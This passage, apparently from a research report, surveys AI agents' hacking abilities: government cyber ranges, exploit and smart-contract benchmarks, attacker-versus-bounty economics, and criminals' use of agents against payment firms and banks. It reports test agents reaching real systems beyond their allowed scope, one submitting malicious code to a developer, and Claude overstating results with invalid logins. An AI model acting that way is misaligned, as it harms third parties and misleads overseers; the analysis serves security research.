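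These results also show that the suite had become too easy. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI could not tell where the models would start to fail. AISI could calculate a time horizon only because it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget on its ranges. The estimates for long tasks also depend on very few human timings.

The estimated doubling time is more reliable than the estimated time horizon of any one model. When AISI left out each earlier model in turn, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results on programming tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply a doubling every 4.2 months. The research firm Lyptus, working with ten security experts, found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At the 50%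 success rate Lyptus used, the best models it tested could do tasks that take an expert about three hours.

It is still unclear whether the jump in spring 2026 began a faster trend. Anthropic's system card argues that Mythos Preview was a one-time improvement, after which progress continued at its earlier pace from a higher level. That conclusion comes from an index of general ability, which could miss a change specific to hacking. Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no sign of the acceleration slowing. In Zero Energy, a model from July failed every attempt and its successors succeeded every time, which supports AISI's view.

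### Turning known flaws into exploits

By April 2026, the public benchmarks for exploit writing had also become too easy, so Anthropic had to measure Mythos Preview by having it search for new vulnerabilities. Academic researchers then published two harder benchmarks.

*ExploitGym* (2026) contains 898 known vulnerabilities. Given two hours for each, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of them and GPT-5.5 for 120, or about 17% and 13%. The researchers had switched off the standard defences that make software flaws harder to exploit. Turning these defences on reduced the success rates substantially, but not to zero.

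A 17% success rate is more useful to an attacker than it sounds, because someone with a list of ten unpatched flaws in a bank's systems needs only one to work. If the chances were independent, the agent would succeed with at least one about 84% of the time. However, the chances are not independent for flaws in similar software, and a bank would normally have the standard defences switched on.

ExploitBench, by Lee and Brumley (2026), measures in more detail how far a model gets. It uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in a component of the Chrome browser, with several protections switched on, and awards up to 16 points for each. The first points are for reaching the flaw and making the program crash, later ones are for gaining increasing control over it, and the last is for running code of the attacker's choice. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.8 points in a single uninterrupted attempt. Gooding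 reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score. The developers ran these tests themselves, so differences in budget or set-up may account for some of the gap.

Both benchmarks tell the model where the flaw is. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular instead had the model look for flaws in real software. It found and exploited several zero-day vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. Successful runs also cost substantially less, assuming the same price per token. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the software's makers and has withheld the technical details.

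### Missing defenders

The most serious gap in these tests is that almost nobody tries to stop the agent. The Decoder points out that in AISI's first ranges, an action that would have set off an alarm on a real network had no consequences. An agent didn't need to avoid detection and could try again after every failure.

Even a small chance of being detected at each step could greatly reduce an agent's chance of completing a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each with a 5% chance of alerting someone who then shuts the attacker out. An agent that never makes a technical mistake would finish only 19% of the time. If the chance of an alert were 1% per step, it would finish 72% of the time. These detection rates are invented, and no published test on a range has measured the real figure for a leading model, so it is hard to convert a score on a range into a chance of success against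 a bank with a competent security team.

Zero Energy partly addresses this gap because its protection software could block some actions automatically. Two models still succeeded. But no person or AI system investigated alerts, so the test does not show whether the models could stay hidden, keep their access or do damage on a live network. AISI says it plans to add active defences to its ranges.

*The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, a paper from Alias Robotics, tested an automated defender that closed connections and changed the network's rules during the attack. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up. This wide range suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the network. Alias Robotics sells security software and so has a commercial interest in the result, but the result still supports the idea that agents' scores on undefended test networks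 overstate what they would achieve against an active defence.

The simulated networks are also small. Zero Energy has no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that build up in large organisations. This makes the test less realistic, but not clearly easier or harder. A large bank has many more ways in for an attacker, including staff who might open a harmful attachment, but an intruder also has much more to search through before finding anything valuable.

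None of AISI's ranges imitated a bank or required the agent to move money. Gaining administrative control of a firm's network is a major step towards stealing from the firm, but a thief would also have to understand how it approves payments, make a false payment look normal and get the money out before anyone reversed it. An agent could be excellent at the tasks in Zero Energy and still fail at these further steps. The tests therefore provide good evidence about the cost of breaking in, but very little about the share of stolen money a criminal could keep.

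Without waiting for more realistic tests, the NCSC cites the progress of leading models as a reason for all organisations to reconsider their risks in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

### Tests that reached real systems

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. No criminal was involved. These accidents are useful evidence because the organisations that owned the systems had not built them for a test.

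The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July had to work out for itself that the company might hold the answers to its exercises and then find a way in. This task is much closer to what a criminal would want from an agent than solving a puzzle. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 events in its investigation.

The incident shows that an agent's ability can carry over from exercises to a working company. A customer with a standard account might not have been able to do the same, because OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards and supplied a lot of computing power. A single success is also not enough to estimate how often such attempts would fail.

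In a similar case in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Anthropic found four cases of its own, which it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the open internet. Claude then gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four tests came from the same outside partner and ran without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, most of them from work unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious.

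Most of the summer's incidents involved basic methods. Martin mentions the reuse of exposed login details. Such methods work against many real organisations, so an agent can be useful to a criminal without being as inventive as the Astra models. But these break-ins are weak evidence that agents could break into a bank that protects its logins well.

AISI also had an accident during a test, and a person noticed it. AISI had given agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs they used it against real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model submitted malicious code to a software developer, who refused it. AISI scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour and found no resulting harm.

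AISI paused its riskiest tests after the incident. By 1 October, it had restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and resumed most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The Zero Energy range had no internet connection, which protected outsiders but also meant that the agents solved it without online information and tools that a criminal's agent could use.

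## Tests in which agents attack cryptocurrency contracts

Unlike any of AISI's ranges, tests on smart contracts require an agent to take money, because an exploit against one of these programs usually moves the money at once. These tests come closest to a controlled measurement of theft by AI agents, although they cover only one unusual kind of target.

### Putting a price on a simulated theft

A flaw in a smart contract is easier to value in dollars than a flaw in a bank's website, where the value depends on what the thief manages to do next. The contract's balance is public, and its source code often is too. Without harming anyone, researchers can copy the state of a blockchain at a chosen moment onto their own computer and let an agent attack the copy, which responds to transactions as the live network would. If the agent ends up with more coins than it started with, the researchers convert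 the gain to dollars at that day's exchange rate.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who ran one of these studies in a research programme with Anthropic, found that the amount an exploit took depended mainly on how much the contract held at the time. They found no meaningful link between the amount taken and the exploit's complexity. The agent's skill still made some difference. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 also drained other pools of money exposed by the same flaw.

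### Thefts the models may have read about

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes A1, software that turns a general language model into an agent for attacking contracts. The agent reads a contract's code, writes an exploit and sees what happens when A1 runs it on a copy of the blockchain. It has five tries and succeeds only if the exploit makes a profit. The profit requirement screens out false reports, which chatbots often produce when asked to look for vulnerabilities.

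Gervais and Zhou tested the agent A1 on 36 contracts with known flaws from real incidents on the Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain blockchains, running it twice on each contract with each of six models. A1 exploited 26 of the contracts (72%) with at least one model, including 17 of the 27 drawn from an existing benchmark and all nine of the others. The 432 runs cost $335 in total, and the simulated thefts totaled $9.33 million.

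A thief could not expect anything like that return, because thieves do not know in advance which contracts are vulnerable. One contract, from a project called Uranium, accounted for $8.59 million, or about 92%, of the takings. To check whether the models were recalling old thefts, Gervais and Zhou removed all the working code from eight contracts and asked the models to name the flaw in each. Most answers were wrong, but three models, including the two strongest, confidently identified Uranium's flaw, so they may have recalled that theft from their training data.

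SCONE-bench, which Xiao and colleagues released in December 2025, is much larger, with 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The contracts come from a public archive of cryptocurrency thefts. Three language models identified cases to exclude because the thief had relied on deception or stolen keys, and people settled the disagreements. Ten models then had eight attempts at each contract, with an hour per attempt. Together they exploited 207 contracts, or 51%, for a simulated $550.1 million. The archive publishes working exploits for its cases, so a model could have seen many of the older exploits during training.

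OpenAI built EVMbench with Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, to test agents on flaws that auditors had found, many of which may never have been used in a theft. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes 117 serious flaws from 40 audits, mostly competitions in which auditors race to find mistakes. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting flaws, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which was about six months older. Agents did worse at the other two tasks. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* gives best scores of 45.6% for finding flaws and 41.5% for repairing them in the first version.

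The 71% figure comes from a selected part of the benchmark. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, count only 24 flaws in the exploit tasks they reran. The contracts sit on an empty practice blockchain rather than a copy of a live one, so the tests can't show how much money an agent would steal. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the cost of running the agents.

Memorization is a problem here too. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that sells contract audits, pointed out that most of the audit reports were public before the best models finished training. It also reviewed some of the newer flaws and judged that at least four could not be exploited. Such errors should distort the scores for finding flaws more than the scores for exploiting them, since an exploit counts only if funds move.

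### Thefts after training ended

A model cannot have memorised a theft that happened after its training data ends. The table separates these cases from the rest.

| Test | Could the models have seen the theft in training? | Contracts | Exploited | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, full set | Mostly yes | 36 | 26 | $9.33 million |
| A1, five latest thefts | Not OpenAI's o3 | 5 | 5 | About $120,000 |
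| SCONE-bench, full set | Mostly yes | 405 | 207 | $550.1 million |
| SCONE-bench, later thefts | No | 34 | 19 | $4.6 million |
| SCONE-bench, 2026 thefts | No | 12 | 12 | $35 million |
| Peng and colleagues | No | 22 | 0 | None |

The agents' total takings are far smaller for the later thefts in both A1 and the original SCONE-bench, partly because there are fewer such thefts. But the success rate in SCONE-bench is similar, at 56% for later thefts and 51% overall, so memory cannot explain most of the agents' success.

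Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report the $35 million in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. They reran SCONE-bench in May with 12 thefts reported after 1 January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, and the next-best model took about $20 million. Cheng and colleagues calculate that the takings of Anthropic's best models have doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, compared with every 1.3 months for leading models in 2025, as found by Xiao and colleagues.

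These doubling times are less reliable than the success counts because a few high-value contracts dominate the totals. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million in the earlier test. In the 2026 set, one contract belonged to Truebit, a cryptocurrency platform that lost about $26 million to real thieves, and only Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 could exploit it. A single success of that size can make the whole curve steeper. All these results predate the GPT-6 Astra models that solved AISI's hardest range.

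Peng and colleagues got a very different result a couple of months earlier. They gave each of five agents six hours on each of 22 real thefts from after mid-February 2026, and no agent made a profit on any of them. The agent that was best at finding flaws still identified 13 of the 20 that the researchers could grade. The agents found many flaws but could not turn any into a profit, whereas EVMbench's developers had concluded from their own test that finding flaws was the main obstacle. The agents often failed because they did not understand how a contract depended on others, or because they gave up after several failed transactions.

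Opus 4.5 succeeded on 13 of 20 later thefts in SCONE-bench, while its successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded on none of the 22 in Peng and colleagues' test. The models are unlikely to have become worse, but the set-ups differed a lot. SCONE-bench gave each agent useful information about the contract, a million coins and eight attempts. Peng and colleagues made the agents collect information about the blockchain and arrange the funds for the attack themselves. This is closer to a thief's starting position, but a competent thief could also write software that does the preparation, as Xiao and colleagues did. Two of the three researchers on Peng's team have ties to BlockSec, a blockchain security company, so they too have a commercial interest in how well agents compare with human auditors. The team tested no model as strong as Mythos Preview.

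### Flaws nobody knew about

Tests on past thefts use contracts already known to be vulnerable, so they cannot show whether searching for new victims would be profitable. Xiao and colleagues therefore also ran tests on contracts with no known flaw. They selected 2,849 of the 9.4 million contracts deployed on Binance Smart Chain between April and October 2025, keeping those that issued a standard type of coin, had public source code, had traded in September and had at least $1,000 available for trading.

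Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each attacked every contract once in simulation. Both found the same two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. The GPT-5 run cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, leaving a profit of $218 before labor costs.

Even that small profit assumes that no one else reaches the money first, and others did find both flaws. A real attacker used one to take about $1,000 four days after the agents had found it. An anonymous volunteer moved the money exposed by the other to safety and returned it to its owners while Xiao and colleagues were arranging a rescue. A thief who reached the money first only half the time would have expected to take $1,847 and to lose $1,629 after costs.

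The result also depended on timing. One of the flaws was worth about $2,500 when the agents found it in October, but could have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available. Because the agents had only two successes, one richer contract would have turned a tiny profit into a large one. The search is therefore good evidence that agents can find new flaws in live contracts, but only weak evidence of how much a thief could expect to earn.

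Costs have probably fallen since then. Most of the money was spent on contracts where the agent found nothing, and a thief with better filters could skip many of these. Over four generations of Claude models, the tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70%. More capable models should also find flaws that GPT-5 missed. But cheaper searches would attract other thieves as well as defenders, and a flawed contract can usually be emptied only once.

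### Why attackers can break even sooner

Gervais and Zhou used A1's costs to compare a thief with an honest researcher who looks for flaws in other people's contracts. Many projects pay such researchers a reward, called a bug bounty, for reporting a flaw privately. In the model, both sides use the same agent at the same cost and each wins the race to a flaw half the time. Their expected gains per contract searched are:

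thief = ρ × V ÷ 2 − c

bounty hunter = ρ × b × V ÷ 2 − c

Here ρ is the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw, V is the amount a thief could take, c is the cost of searching one contract, and b is the bounty as a share of V. Gervais and Zhou set c at $3, ρ at one in 1,000 and b at 10%. Finding one flaw then costs $3,000 on average. The thief reaches it first only half the time, so a flaw must be worth at least $6,000 for the search to break even. The bounty hunter receives a tenth as much, so needs a flaw worth at least $60,000 to break even.

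The gap between attackers and defenders can also widen over time, because each side can spend what it earns on more searches. A $100,000 theft would pay for about 33,000 searches, while the bounty on the same flaw would pay for about 3,300.

The tenfold difference comes entirely from the 10% bounty, but the dollar figures depend on the other assumptions. If only one contract in 100,000 were vulnerable, the thief would break even at $600,000 and the bounty hunter at $6 million. The assumed search cost is also slightly low, since runs with the strongest model in the A1 tests averaged $3.59. At that price, the break-even points would be $7,180 and $71,800. The calculation leaves out hardware, the work of checking results, the thief's risk of prison and the cost of turning coins into ordinary money.

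Xiao and colleagues searched 2,849 new contracts and found two that were vulnerable, or about one in 1,400. As a rough check, that is not far from ρ, the assumed rate. At a cost of $1.22 per contract and with half the races lost, a thief would need an average of $3,476 per flaw to break even, but the two flaws averaged $1,847.

A contract's owner is in a better position than a bounty hunter, because the owner stands to lose all of V and can search the contract before launch, without competing against anyone. If a thief would certainly exploit any flaw the owner missed, a $3 search that always finds flaws is worthwhile once $3,000 is at risk. The model is therefore a good argument for larger bounties and for checking contracts before they hold money, but it does not show that defence is generally unaffordable.

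### Real thefts

None of these studies traces a real theft to an AI agent. The Record's *At least $26 million in crypto stolen from Truebit platform* (2026) reports that the company blamed "one or more malicious actors" for the January attack. Models including Mythos Preview later reproduced the theft, but this does not mean that an agent carried out the original. If anything, the test is weak evidence against that, since the earlier Anthropic models that Cheng and colleagues tried could not exploit the contract in eight attempts. The attacker could still have been a person using AI for part of the work, or an agent built on another company's model.

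The attacker who took $1,000 from one of the new contracts is equally hard to classify. The timing shows that someone else found the flaw at about the same time as the agents, but not how they found it.

A blockchain records each transaction and the addresses involved, but not who or what found the flaw used in an attack. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, point out that addresses are not tied to real identities, which may make an agent's activity hard to distinguish from a person's. Speed is also poor evidence that an agent was involved, because ordinary trading programs act within seconds too. Firmly attributing an attack to an agent would require evidence from outside the blockchain, such as an AI company's records of the attacker's requests or the attacker's own computer. Total losses can't show that agents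 were responsible either, because they also include North Korea's thefts and money taken with stolen wallet keys.

### Differences from banks

The biggest difference between contracts and banks is what happens after a successful exploit. Marino and Juels explain that blockchains deliberately lack the controls that let banks stop or reverse payments and identify customers. The main exceptions are the exchanges where people turn coins into ordinary money, and some stablecoins (coins tied to the value of a currency), whose issuers can freeze them. The amount taken in a simulated theft from a contract is therefore a fair estimate of what a real thief could take, though the thief might not be able to spend it all. The same estimate would be misleading for a bank, which might stop the payment before it left.

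An agent attacking a contract can also read its code and test exploits on an exact copy, failing repeatedly without alerting anyone. AISI's ranges lack human defenders, which makes scores on them hard to apply to a bank. That lack is less of a problem in contract tests, because a real thief could practise in the same way. A bank's code is private and no outsider has a perfect copy of its systems, so an agent has to learn on the live network, where failed attempts may reveal it. A bank can also repair a flaw, whereas a contract's code usually cannot change after launch.

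Xiao and colleagues argue that exploiting contracts takes similar skills to exploiting other software, and that their dollar figures are a lower bound on the economic impact of AI hacking more broadly. The first claim is reasonable, but the figures are not a lower bound on thefts from banks, since no agent in the tests had to get a payment past a bank's checks. The same skills could still help someone steal from a bank. Xiao and colleagues expect agents to search open-source software next because anyone can read it. Banks use a lot of this software, and an agent could find a flaw in it without seeing any of a bank's own code. The agent would still have to work out where the bank uses the flawed component and whether the flaw leads to anything that can send money.

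## What AI companies and investigators have found criminals doing

Direct evidence about real criminals comes mainly from AI companies' records of what users ask their models to do, and from files that attackers leave open to the internet on their own servers. These sources show criminals using agents to break into payment firms, retailers and cryptocurrency businesses and to copy large amounts of data, but they contain much less evidence of stolen money.

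### Two partial views

An AI company can see what a user asked for and what the model did, so it may be able to tell who chose the target and how often a person stepped in. Victims can rarely find out either of these things. But the company sees only its own users, so it can't track a criminal who switches to a competitor or downloads an open-weight model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Several of the groups it describes ran attacks through AI access stolen from businesses. This makes the records harder to interpret, because the groups' activity appeared under a legitimate customer's name. The victims also paid for the computing, so some criminals' cost per attack is even lower than the estimates based on list prices.

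An exposed server can give a fuller picture of one operation, because it may hold the attacker's notes, the stolen data and the records of several models. Investigators usually find such servers because someone made a mistake. In a case from July 2026, an AI agent exposed its own working files by mistake after scanning more than 460 targets for a Chinese-speaking criminal and helping breach at least three organisations, according to CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026). This evidence leaves out criminals who secure their servers properly, who may well be more capable.

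Both kinds of evidence are also skewed towards striking cases. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable it has found, not as typical misuse. Most of the firms that publish what they find on exposed servers sell security products, so they have a reason to pick alarming examples. The number of published cases is therefore a poor guide to what share of financial crime involves agents.

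### Anthropic's study of banned accounts

A study of many accounts gives a better idea of ordinary misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each user had done, split the summaries into individual actions and matched those to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. They sorted the resulting 13,873 actions by stage of attack.

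| What users had Claude help with | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

This count can include actions that failed or had no real victim. Most users wanted help preparing an attack. Few had the model move through a network they had already entered, which is the kind of work AISI's ranges test. The study ended in March 2026, a month before a model first completed one of those ranges, so criminals may since have found agents more useful for this work.

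Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm the person wanted, and the damage that followed or could have followed. Security teams more often multiply such factors, which gives a score of zero if any factor is missing. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that someone who had built working malware would still score highly without a known victim. The score therefore measures how worrying a case looks and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

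The share of users who scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. It could explain all of it only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching these users and no better at catching lower-risk ones. That is possible, particularly because the score draws on the company's own detection systems, but the kind of help users sought also changed. Requests related to finding accounts inside a victim's network became 8.9% more common, while requests for help with phishing fell by 8.6%.

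Users' technical ability was only weakly correlated with the rest of their risk score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This is roughly what one would expect if a shortage of skill had been holding criminals back and was now easing. However, attempting 16 techniques with a model's help is easier than making them work against a bank.

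Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts that had enough detail to classify, so the sample is not random even among the accounts Anthropic banned. The study has no comparison group of criminals who do not use AI, so it cannot show how common AI use is among criminals. It also did not measure what any of the users earned.

### What people still did

In its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from several organisations and extort them. The Japan Times (2025) reported at least 17 victims, including health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal ran the operation but left some important decisions to Claude. According to The Hacker News (2025), Claude chose which data to steal and used the victims' financial records to work out how much they could pay. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

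Carlini and colleagues had predicted this kind of tailored extortion when they tested a model on the Enron emails. The sums are what the criminal demanded, and victims may have paid much less or nothing.

An espionage campaign followed three months later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treated it as the closest known case to a fully autonomous attack, and Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Fortune (2025) reported that the group had tried to get into about 30 organisations around the world. People selected the targets and built the software that let Claude Code carry out the attack. After that, they had to step in only at a few key moments.

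Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's account because the company had published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that others could use to check it. Anthropic also reported that Claude had overstated its results and had sometimes claimed to have found logins that did not work, so people still had to check its output. The company's September 2026 report does list technical traces for several cases. Microsoft had independently described part of one of these cases, a Russian espionage operation, in July.

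The espionage group would have been easy to miss by the usual measures. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of users whom Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk, yet it received the maximum risk score of 100. Unlike those users, it had an agent that linked the steps together and decided what to do next. Anthropic says all the types of attacker it investigates have since adopted this approach, helped by free software that reproduces much of what the group had to build.

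People did more of the work in the Mexican breach, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and included several break-ins done by hand. According to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*, Claude Code sent about 75% of the commands to government computers, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 helped analyse what came back. This does not mean Claude Code made a similar share of the decisions, because an agent can issue hundreds of commands to carry out one instruction.

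Nearly everything known about the breach comes from the security firm Gambit, and accounts based on its work differ. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) attributes the attack to one person, while Live Science attributes it to a small group. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* counts at least ten victims, including a financial institution, instead of nine. The stolen data came to about 150 gigabytes and included records on 195 million taxpayers. That number is well above Mexico's population, so it must include companies, dead people or duplicates.

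By the summer of 2026, agents were doing most of the technical work in the majority of the hacking cases Anthropic chose to publish. People still picked the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In one case, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its business customers. They then took login sessions for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. These are agent-run attacks as this report defines them. None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

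### Stolen cards and extortion

Anthropic suspects that the criminals in that case belong to ShinyHunters, a loose collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. Its affiliates also stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to pressure the company into paying a ransom. One French-speaking member ran an online shop for stolen cards. The criminals already knew how to make money from stolen data, and agents helped them get more of it.

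Another Russian-speaking criminal had a history of breaking into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. This person took 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million through extortion or a sale. Anthropic also found that the criminal had automated opening accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, including the identity checks, and was storing the verified accounts for later use.

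That last finding matters to the argument that cashing out limits theft, because if software can produce verified accounts in bulk, the supply of places to send stolen money may be less fixed than Florêncio and Herley assumed. But Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts there were, and they were not bank accounts. An exchange can also close an account when it notices suspicious transfers.

Card details have been the most common financial target in the cases investigators found on exposed servers. In September 2026, Gambit described a single operator whose agents had carried out more than 100 attacks. The agents breached 27 organisations and stole over 600,000 card records, according to Ofonagoro's *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (2026). *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records* (Ahmed, 2026) adds that the agents installed software on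 shopping sites to copy card details as customers paid.

Between 17 and 25 November 2026, one operator directed a freely available penetration-testing agent at 26 payment and affiliate-marketing companies. The security firm SOCRadar found the operator's server, and ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) summarises the results. Three payment processors, one in Spain, one in Britain and one serving Russia, lost data on 737,793 different cards. Of these, 400,250 had not expired, and 184,965 came with the security code that many online shops ask for.

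SOCRadar has medium confidence that AI agents carried out the final theft of the card data, and higher confidence that they took part in the earlier search for weaknesses. It had not seen the cards for sale, although the operator had formatted the data the way criminal card shops do.

At about $3 per target, trying all 26 companies would have cost about $78. The thief could recover that by selling the unexpired cards for a fiftieth of a cent each, so the cost of running the agents hardly affects whether the crime is profitable. The thief's income depends on finding buyers, whose own income depends on how quickly banks cancel the cards. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reports that another hacker's agents breached more than 100 company websites for about $50 in total. Both costs per target are far below the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost, most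 likely because the real victims were much easier to break into.

### Cryptocurrency firms

Stolen wallet keys should be easier to turn into money than stolen cards. Panwar, of the security firm CloudSEK, examined a server that a Chinese-speaking criminal had left open in July 2026, which held more than 142,000 files. The criminal used a phone to assign tasks to several AI agents, which attacked cryptocurrency exchanges, trading services and other firms without stopping for approval. CloudSEK sells security services, but Panwar was careful to count a firm as breached only if the files contained data from that firm, regardless of what the criminal had claimed in the notes. About 34 entries met that standard.

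The server also held private keys or recovery phrases for hundreds of customers' wallets. Most of them came from a different gang, which had tricked the owners into typing them into fake websites and then left its database unprotected. The criminal had copied them from that gang, so they are not evidence of a large theft by AI agents.

Panwar found little evidence of stolen coins. The one transfer described in detail came from a test network, where coins have no market value. In another attack, the criminal obtained encrypted wallet keys and balances from a trading service. They also read a payment platform's list of withdrawals, including customers' names and bank details, and used hacked computers to mine cryptocurrency. The agents were clearly good at breaking into systems and collecting data, but it is unknown whether they made the criminal much money.

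This case closely resembles the one in which an agent exposed its own files. In both, a Chinese-speaking criminal used the same open-source agent software in July 2026 and controlled it through the same messaging app. The two reports may be about the same person, which is a reason not to estimate the growth of such crime by counting reports.

### Banks and payment firms

Evidence of agents attacking banks is more recent and harder to assess. In October 2026, the start-up Straiker identified a group called CyberCartel that had used agents against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America, according to The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks*. The agents ran on models from Anthropic, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Straiker says in *CARLIY0S* that its evidence came from the group's own systems. Straiker sells security products for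 AI agents and advertises to banks.

It is unclear how many of the 400 institutions the group breached. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* refers to data stolen from over 400 institutions, whereas The Information describes them as targets. El Punto Crítico's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) calls the attacks alleged. It reports that on 24 September Straiker found a database of 4,493 records, including passwords and access keys.

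Tom's Hardware also reports that the group got into individual customers' bank accounts with little human input. Of the claims in these cases, this one comes closest to theft from a bank. It is not established how much money left the accounts or how much the banks recovered.

"Fully automated" does not necessarily mean "fully autonomous" here. CyberCartel has attacked businesses in the region since at least 2012, so people had probably chosen to target Latin American finance long before any agent was involved. Like the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, the group consisted of established criminals who used agents to reach more victims, which complicates the idea that agents mainly enable beginners to steal from banks.

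Two larger security firms have described similar activity. Trend Micro reported two campaigns in which agents drove intrusions into government bodies and financial organisations in several Latin American countries, the first beginning in late 2025. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, also reported two campaigns, whose victims included Mexican ministries and water utilities. These independent reports make it more likely that the general pattern is real. However, security firms use their own names for the groups they track, so some of the reports may concern the same attackers as the Mexican breach.

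In June 2026, Hunt.io, which sells security services, found a case that has less to do with finance than descriptions of it suggest. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes government breaches in Afghanistan and Thailand, intrusions at two companies in Taiwan, and preparations for phishing in the United States. The attackers used Claude Code to carry out the work and a DeepSeek model to do the reasoning. Against financial firms, they obtained account data for four users at a large payment company and failed to guess passwords elsewhere. Hunt.io suspects a link to China but does not name a group, and the choice of government victims suggests spying more than theft.

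Officials blamed agents for some of that autumn's breaches at South Korean banks and Indian financial firms too, but on different kinds of evidence.

### Crime that uses AI without agents

Much AI-assisted fraud still looks ordinary. In July 2026, the security firm Elastic described criminals who were robbing customers of Mexican banks, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges. A language model appeared to have helped write their software, but people ran the fraud and pushed victims into phone calls, according to Tarre's *Elastic finds AI-assisted banking fraud ring in Mexico* (2026). Elastic found no sign of autonomous agents. Rapid7's *Operation ASTERIX* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency fraud run in much the same way. The criminals used AI to write and repair code for fake wallet apps, and stole from people by calling them and sending them to fake websites.

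Criminals who use agents sometimes keep a person in charge of each stage. In one operation that SOCRadar found, someone reviewed the agents' plan before sending them to work. The operation collected login keys for payment accounts, checked which accounts had money in them, and tracked about 100,000 cryptocurrency addresses. Herley thought that having to sort valuable accounts from worthless ones would make individual attention too expensive, but software now does much of that sorting.

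OpenAI reported in October 2025 that criminals were using AI to speed up old methods and had not gained new attack abilities from its models. OpenAI's summary was reasonable for most misuse at the time, but it came before the models that could complete AISI's ranges. By May 2026, criminals had gained a new ability. Vicens and Tabahriti report in *Hackers Pushing Innovation in AI-Enabled Hacking Operations, Google Says* (2026) that Google had found a prominent cybercrime group using AI to discover an unknown software flaw.

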